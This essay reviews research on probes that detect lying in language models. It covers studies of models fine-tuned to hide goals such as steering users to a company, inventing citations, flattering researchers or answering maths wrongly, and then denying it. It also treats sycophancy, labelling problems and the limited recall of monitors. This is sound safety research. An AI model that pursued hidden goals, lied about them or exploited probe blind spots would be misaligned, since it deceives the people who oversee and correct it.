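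The researchers then trained a probe on simple facts, including questions where the system prompt called for the wrong answer, so that following the prompt meant answering falsely. When true and false answers followed the same character's prompt, this probe scored 0.98, compared with 0.89 for a similar probe trained without those questions. The higher score may not reflect better detection of belief. The test included only questions that the model normally answers correctly, so a probe that detected only whether an answer was false would do just as well.

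A detector trained on varied data may still do poorly on an unfamiliar kind of lie. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to report whether they had lied, a more flexible method than a linear probe. Training on half of the lie types raised AUROC on those types from 0.60 to 0.95, but AUROC on the other types reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than prompting the model without training. Combining more datasets did not improve transfer, which worked best between lies that looked alike, such as two kinds of pretended inability.

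These results are compatible with the successes of varied training. Kumar tested probes on new styles but not on new kinds of deception, and Ying and colleagues trained their joint probe on examples from every dataset they tested it on. Detecting an unfamiliar kind of lie is harder, particularly when nothing in the transcript gives it away, as in three of the settings where *Telling FIBS* (2026) tests its probes.

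## Insincerity the text does not reveal, and what a detector can conclude

Two language models deny having a hidden goal of steering customers towards a cloud company called Bird Labs. Researchers trained the first model to pursue that goal, so it is lying, while the second has no such goal and is telling the truth. An ironist leaves clues because she wants her audience to notice that she doesn't mean what she says, but these two denials can be identical. A probe can tell them apart only if the activations reflect what each model believes about itself.

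Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues tested this case in *Telling FIBS*. Their probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At the chosen cut-off, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

### Training on mismatches

Hollinsworth and colleagues try to detect knowing falsehoods. A reply contains one if it states at least one thing the model believes is false, even if the statement happens to be true, like the remark of Sartre's prisoner. They accept three kinds of evidence about belief. The transcript may establish the fact, for example through a search result the model has just read. The model may reliably state the fact when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, or its training may have required it to learn the fact. A falsehood is contextual if the transcript establishes the belief, and otherwise introspective.

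Contextual falsehoods are easier to collect because the same transcript can train probes for any model. The researchers assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a falsehood, from 28 sources such as fact-checking questions, bargaining games and misreported search results. They trained probes on these transcripts and tested the probes on introspective falsehoods.

Most of the transcripts contain an honest or deceptive exchange followed by a question, often something like "Did you respond truthfully just now?" The answer "Yes" is honest after an honest exchange and a lie after a deceptive one, and "No" is the reverse. Most sources contain all four combinations in equal numbers. A probe that detects only the earlier deception, or only the wording of the answer, therefore does no better than guessing on these questions, and no weighted sum of those two features can separate the lies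 from the honest answers.

The tests on hidden goals have the same structure. After a model's denial, the researchers add "Did you respond truthfully?" and subtract the probe's score for the answer "No" from its score for "Yes". If the activation were the sum of one part that depends on the denial and another that depends on the answer, the first part would cancel in the subtraction. With scores that are weighted sums of the activation, the difference would then be the same after a lie as after an honest denial. The cancellation isn't exact because the linear probes convert their scores to probabilities before subtracting. But a linear probe could also have learned almost nothing from the four balanced combinations if the activation had this form.

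The linear probes succeeded. The simplest detector averaged the outputs of ordinary linear probes at six layers. The most flexible, the axial probe, was a small neural network that took input from the same six layers at every token of the last question and answer. The table covers eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to hide a different behaviour. The researchers removed the reasoning the models wrote before their denials, because that reasoning often mentioned the hidden behaviour.

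| Hidden behaviour | AUROC, linear probes | AUROC, axial probe | AUROC, self-report | Lies the axial probe caught at 2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Deflects requests that could harm animals | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Invents citations on AI safety | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
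| Favours itself when comparing assistants | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
| Answers maths questions wrongly in English | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 40% |

The median of 0.90 for linear probes is the best evidence so far that a model can store something like a mismatch between what it believes and what it asserts in a linearly readable form. A fixed response to certain topics couldn't explain good scores across most of the eight models. The lies and honest denials do differ in topic, because each model lies about its own behaviour and is honest about the others', but a topic that goes with lying in one model goes with honesty in the rest.

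The Bird Labs model was by far the easiest case. For a typical hidden behaviour, the axial probe caught only 40% of the lies at a 2% false alarm rate, despite a median AUROC of 0.91.

The self-report column makes the probes look less impressive. Self-report uses no probe, only the probabilities the model assigns to admitting and denying that it had been untruthful. It matched the axial probe's median and did much better on the two models that made assumptions about the user's gender. The models lied in their replies, but their word probabilities leaned towards admitting it. Anyone who can read activations can usually read these probabilities too.

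A further test of the Bird Labs model shows that the probe responds to more than the words of the denial. The model pursues its goal only when the system prompt marks the user as an enterprise customer. For free customers, it behaves like the original model. The probe flagged 94% of the model's denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of its denials to free customers, although the prompts differed by only one line.

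The probes also worked on falsehoods that no one had trained into a model for the experiment. Models developed in China often repeat official positions on sensitive political questions, and on 90 such questions the AUROC was at least 0.98 for every probe in all but the smallest model. This test was easier because the researchers used only answers that an AI judge considered clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, and because anyone who knows the facts could spot the false answers from the text. The researchers count these falsehoods as introspective because they assume that the only available monitors are censored too. The probes also generally detected sabotage by AI agents at least as well as language models that read a record of the agents' actions.

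### More data or a larger probe?

Seven of the eight models came from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), an earlier study with much less encouraging results. It surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to hide something, and found little evidence that most of these models believed what they were supposedly hiding. For example, a model trained to say the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might say so by reflex.

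They therefore trained 13 new models and kept only lies where the model's written reasoning showed the belief. They also checked whether some of the beliefs affected unrelated tasks. For example, they had the models that assumed the user's gender translate sentences into French, where the speaker's gender can change a word's ending. Across such tasks, the versions based on Qwen 3.6 acted on the assumed gender 78% of the time.

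Lie detectors that worked on instructed lies did much worse on these models. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest replies it leaves unflagged. Random guessing scores 0.5. The score for Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method fell from 0.85 to 0.52, and the score for a probe trained on answers to "did you lie in the last message?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

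Part of the problem was that the cut-offs suited the new models badly, since both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75. The researchers had set the cut-offs so that 1% of replies to an ordinary set of instructions would raise an alarm.

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their axial probe with this earlier follow-up probe on the seven hidden behaviours the studies share. The median AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.94. To see how much of the gain came from the larger probe, they also trained single-layer linear probes on their own data. These scored 0.86 at the best layer and 0.74 at the worst of the four deeper layers. They estimate that the change in probe accounts for 0.09 of the 0.19 gain when measured against the best layer, and all of it when measured against the worst. The training data and all other differences, including the questions and the choice of base models, therefore account for at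 most about 0.11.

The study therefore doesn't show that its large dataset was the main reason for the improvement, or that detecting lies requires a non-linear detector. Besides being non-linear, the axial probe differs from a single-layer linear probe by combining layers and tokens. With the follow-up question added, the median was 0.90 for linear probes averaged over six layers, 0.89 for a non-linear version of them, and 0.91 for the axial probe. Combining layers or asking a direct question may matter more than non-linearity.

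The 0.94 is probably also too high, because the model's written reasoning stayed in the context in that comparison, and a probe could have picked up the hidden goal from that text. The figures in the table come from transcripts without the reasoning, so they are a better measure of what the activations reveal.

### Agreement and praise

A model can also be insincere by agreeing with a user it thinks is wrong, or by praising work it thinks is poor. Researchers usually call both sycophancy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong et al., 2025) tested whether the two behaviors share a representation. If a user claims that 18 − 12 is 5, for example, the reply "You are brilliant. I think 18 − 12 = 5." contains both insincere agreement and praise. Agreeing that 18 − 12 is 6 would be genuine agreement. The study used only questions that the model answered correctly when no one suggested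 an answer.

In Qwen3-30B, difference-of-means directions for genuine and insincere agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine of about 0.99, but the cosine fell to 0.07 by layer 25. Between layers 20 and 30, the directions separated the two kinds of agreement with an AUROC above 0.97. Praise was readable by layer 8, and its direction stayed nearly perpendicular to the others. This order fits the prediction that a mismatch becomes readable in later layers than a concept visible in the words.

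Steering gave more ambiguous results. Adding the direction for insincere agreement made the model agree with more false claims, while its agreement with true claims barely changed. If the direction simply encoded falsehood, adding it should have reduced agreement with true claims, so this result counts against that explanation. The direction could also be a general push towards agreement, because the model already agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones before steering, so only agreement with false claims could increase. The reverse experiment, which steered away from genuine agreement, had the same weakness because insincere agreement was already close to zero and had almost no room to fall.

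A harder set of questions avoids much of this problem. On these questions, the model endorsed the user's misinformation 49.8% of the time before steering. Steering along the direction for insincere agreement changed that rate 4.5 times as much as any other behaviour. Vennemeyer and colleagues also found that the steering still worked after they removed the directions for genuine agreement and praise. Insincere agreement therefore seems to have an at least partly separate direction.

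We can learn less about flattery from the study, because it doesn't distinguish sincere from insincere praise. Its praise direction could be a surface concept that applies equally to both. To test flattery, researchers would need a model to praise good and bad work in similar words, along with independent evidence of how the model judged each. The hidden-goal model that gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback is close to such a test, but the probes there detected only the model's denial that it does this.

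*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) tested two much smaller models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. The models answered trivia questions, then answered again after a challenge such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" They replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 42% and 43% of cases, respectively. The researchers tried to predict this from the activations just before the second answer and found almost no signal.

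On 52 examples from Qwen, a difference-of-means direction had an AUROC of 0.81 on the examples used to compute it, but 0.53 on unseen questions. With all the data, the best AUROCs on unseen questions were 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama, at best barely better than shuffled labels could produce. The same procedure detected whether there had been a challenge at all with an AUROC of 1.00, although that is easy because a challenge adds text to the conversation.

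These results are compatible with the clear separation in the larger models. Vennemeyer and colleagues read the activations after the model had agreed, while Aamir and Bin Adil tried to predict what it was about to do. A change of answer may also be sincere. *BASIL* (2025) points out that a challenge can contain valid evidence, so changing the answer may be a rational update. A small model with low confidence in its first answer may sincerely update when someone claims to be an expert. If the examples mix sincere and insincere changes, a direction fitted to them would look weak as a measure of insincerity even if the model had a good direction for it.

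### False statements that deceive no one

Actors, novelists and people telling jokes say false things without trying to deceive anyone. A detector of knowing falsehoods might flag all of these statements, because it is built to detect a mismatch between statement and belief. These would be false alarms for someone who wants to catch deception.

Probes respond to some role-play. In tests by von Klinski and colleagues, one deception probe usually gave higher scores to a model's false in-character answers than to its true ones, even when the model gave both under the same character's prompt.

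The labels in Telling FIBS encourage this behaviour because they mark a false statement as false even if the speaker's role calls for it. The training data include thousands of statements from the games Among Us and Werewolf, where all the players know that some of them have to lie. If the probe flagged every bluff in such a game, it would be doing what it was trained to do, but the alarms would be useless to anyone monitoring the model.

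The rules are less clear about irony. They never penalise opinions or polite phrasing, so a sarcastic "Great job" would probably count as honest. They don't specify how to treat an ironic statement of fact, such as "The database is in perfect health" after someone has deleted it. None of the 28 sources focuses on irony, jokes or fiction. Some include excerpts from novels, but the questions are about the passage's content, so an accurate answer about a character counts as true.

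Some of the labelled lies are absurd enough to sound like jokes. In one, a governor's main policy is to expand Alabama's alligator hunting season. In another, a Mughal emperor builds a railway with elephant-drawn carriages. A probe trained on such examples may be especially likely to flag absurd humour, but we can't tell whether it does from its false-alarm rate on honest denials of a hidden goal. A direct test would compare the probe's scores for the same false sentence when it is presented as a lie, a joke, a line of fiction and an ironic remark.

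### Can anyone label deception?

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to test a deception detector. The paper focuses mainly on strategic deception, where a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. Labeling an example requires knowing the model's beliefs and goals, and both are hard to establish.

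Hopkins and colleagues repeat the objection that apparent deception may be a reflex. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarised loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities but penalised it for mentioning nationality, and it learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It could have been hiding its reasons from a monitor, or have acquired a habit without any awareness of being monitored.

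Role-play is another problem, because a model that writes a character's deception may not intend to deceive a real person. In one benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who conceals a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply reads like fiction, describing the agent snapping to attention and calling his face "a mask of professional calm".

Their last objection is that a prompt can change what a model believes. When they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. But Gemini dropped most roles from the secret-agent benchmark as soon as someone told it to stop role-playing. If the prompt about Qwen really changed Gemini's belief about its identity, calling itself Qwen was an honest mistake.

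Detecting knowing falsehood instead of deception removes the need to establish intent, but Smith and colleagues think most of the difficulty remains. In fiction, for example, one could say that a model playing a role always speaks falsely, even when its character tells the truth, or that fictional statements aren't false at all. They suggest that detecting every knowing falsehood would catch all strategic deception, but it would miss Mary's deception, because she misled John about Valentino with a true statement.

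Hollinsworth and colleagues reply that their definition avoids many of these problems but not all. This seems right for contextual falsehoods, because the transcript usually shows what the model had reason to believe. They estimate that only 0.74% of their labels are wrong, but this measures agreement with an AI judge that applies their rules, not whether the rules correctly identify what the model believes.

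The objection about changing beliefs still applies to introspective falsehoods. One of their tests finds an answer that the model gives ten times out of ten, then uses a hint to make it answer differently. They treat the new answer as a lie, but the hint may have changed the model's belief.

The maths model is the clearest example of this difficulty. After training, it answered maths questions wrongly in English and denied doing so, but the axial probe had an AUROC of only 0.63 on its denials. The researchers suggest that the model may not believe it has this goal when someone merely asks about it. A second method, in which another model reads the activations, also did worst on this case. When the researchers put an example of the behaviour in the previous turn, the probe's AUROC rose to 0.93.

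That explanation may be correct, but if a low score can mean that the label was wrong, the same labels can't show how often the probe misses lies. The experiment with the example doesn't settle the matter either, because the wrong maths answer is then visible in the transcript. That context partly reveals that the denial is insincere, so an attentive reader could catch it too.

Cooney and colleagues describe a related circularity. To prove that a model is lying, a researcher first has to detect its real belief by some other means, so the test set includes only lies that some method can already detect. Both studies select lies by looking for the belief in the model's written reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues hide that reasoning from the probe, but their results still describe only lies where the model had written down its real belief. A model that deceives without writing down its reasons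 could look quite different inside.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a company monitors 100,000 replies, and 1 in 1,000 is a lie. A probe with the Bird Labs figures, 94% recall and 3% false alarms, catches 94 of the 100 lies. It also flags 2,997 of the 99,900 honest replies. Only 94 of the 3,091 alarms, or about 3%, are correct.

The probe is still informative, because a flagged reply is 30 times as likely to be a lie as a random reply. That could justify a quick second check, but not an accusation. At the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the alarms to be correct. With the more typical recall of 40% at a 2% false-alarm rate, only about 2% of alarms would be correct.

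False but harmless statements could spoil an otherwise excellent detector. If 1% of the honest replies are fiction or role-play and the probe flags half of those, they add about 500 false alarms, five times the number of lies. Validation data should therefore contain stories, jokes, irony and games in roughly the proportions expected in use. It should also include many honest replies, because a probe that raises no false alarms on 434 of them, the number for the Bird Labs model, could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 0.7% (at 95% confidence). Establishing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 honest replies with no false alarms.

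A cut-off that works on one model may fail on another, even when the probe still ranks most false answers above honest ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues set cut-offs that gave a 5% false-alarm rate on their own data and applied them to the political questions. On the large Chinese model Kimi K3, the linear probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 but caught only 17% of the false answers, while the axial probe caught them all. On the smallest Qwen model, the axial probe also flagged most of the honest answers. Small errors in setting a cut-off can also change the results. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported catching at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false-alarm rate, but the figure fell to 73% when Cooney and colleagues corrected a discrepancy in the code that set the cut-off.

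How confident an auditor should be after an alarm also depends on how likely a lie was beforehand. If an auditor puts the chance that a model has a particular hidden goal at 1 in 10, an alarm from a detector with the Bird Labs figures raises it to 78%. Silence is weaker evidence, since a probe with 40% recall and a 2% false alarm rate that stays silent lowers the chance of a hidden goal only from 50% to 38%. Repeating the question wouldn't help much if the same blind spot affected every answer.

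Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that detectors will contribute to audits alongside other evidence. The strong hope, which they consider far out of reach, is that detectors will support claims such as being 95% sure that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal. The newer probes rank lies better, but a detector that catches 94% of one model's lies and 5% of another's can't support such a claim about a third model whose lies no one has identified.

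The weak hope is more realistic, especially if the other evidence fails on different cases. If two independent signals as good as the Bird Labs probe both flagged a statement, a 1 in 1,000 chance that it was a lie would rise to about 50%. Probes and self-reports aren't fully independent, since both draw on the same model's activations, but they miss different lies. At a 2% false alarm rate, the axial probe caught 42% of the lies about giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, while self-report caught 7%. For the model that assumed its user was a woman, the probe caught 48% and self-report caught 74%.

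Behavioural evidence can be even more independent, because it doesn't depend on the model's answers about itself. If a probe flags a model's claim not to know the user's gender, an auditor can ask for a French translation of "Yesterday I went to the bakery" and see whether the model writes the masculine *allé* or the feminine *allée*.
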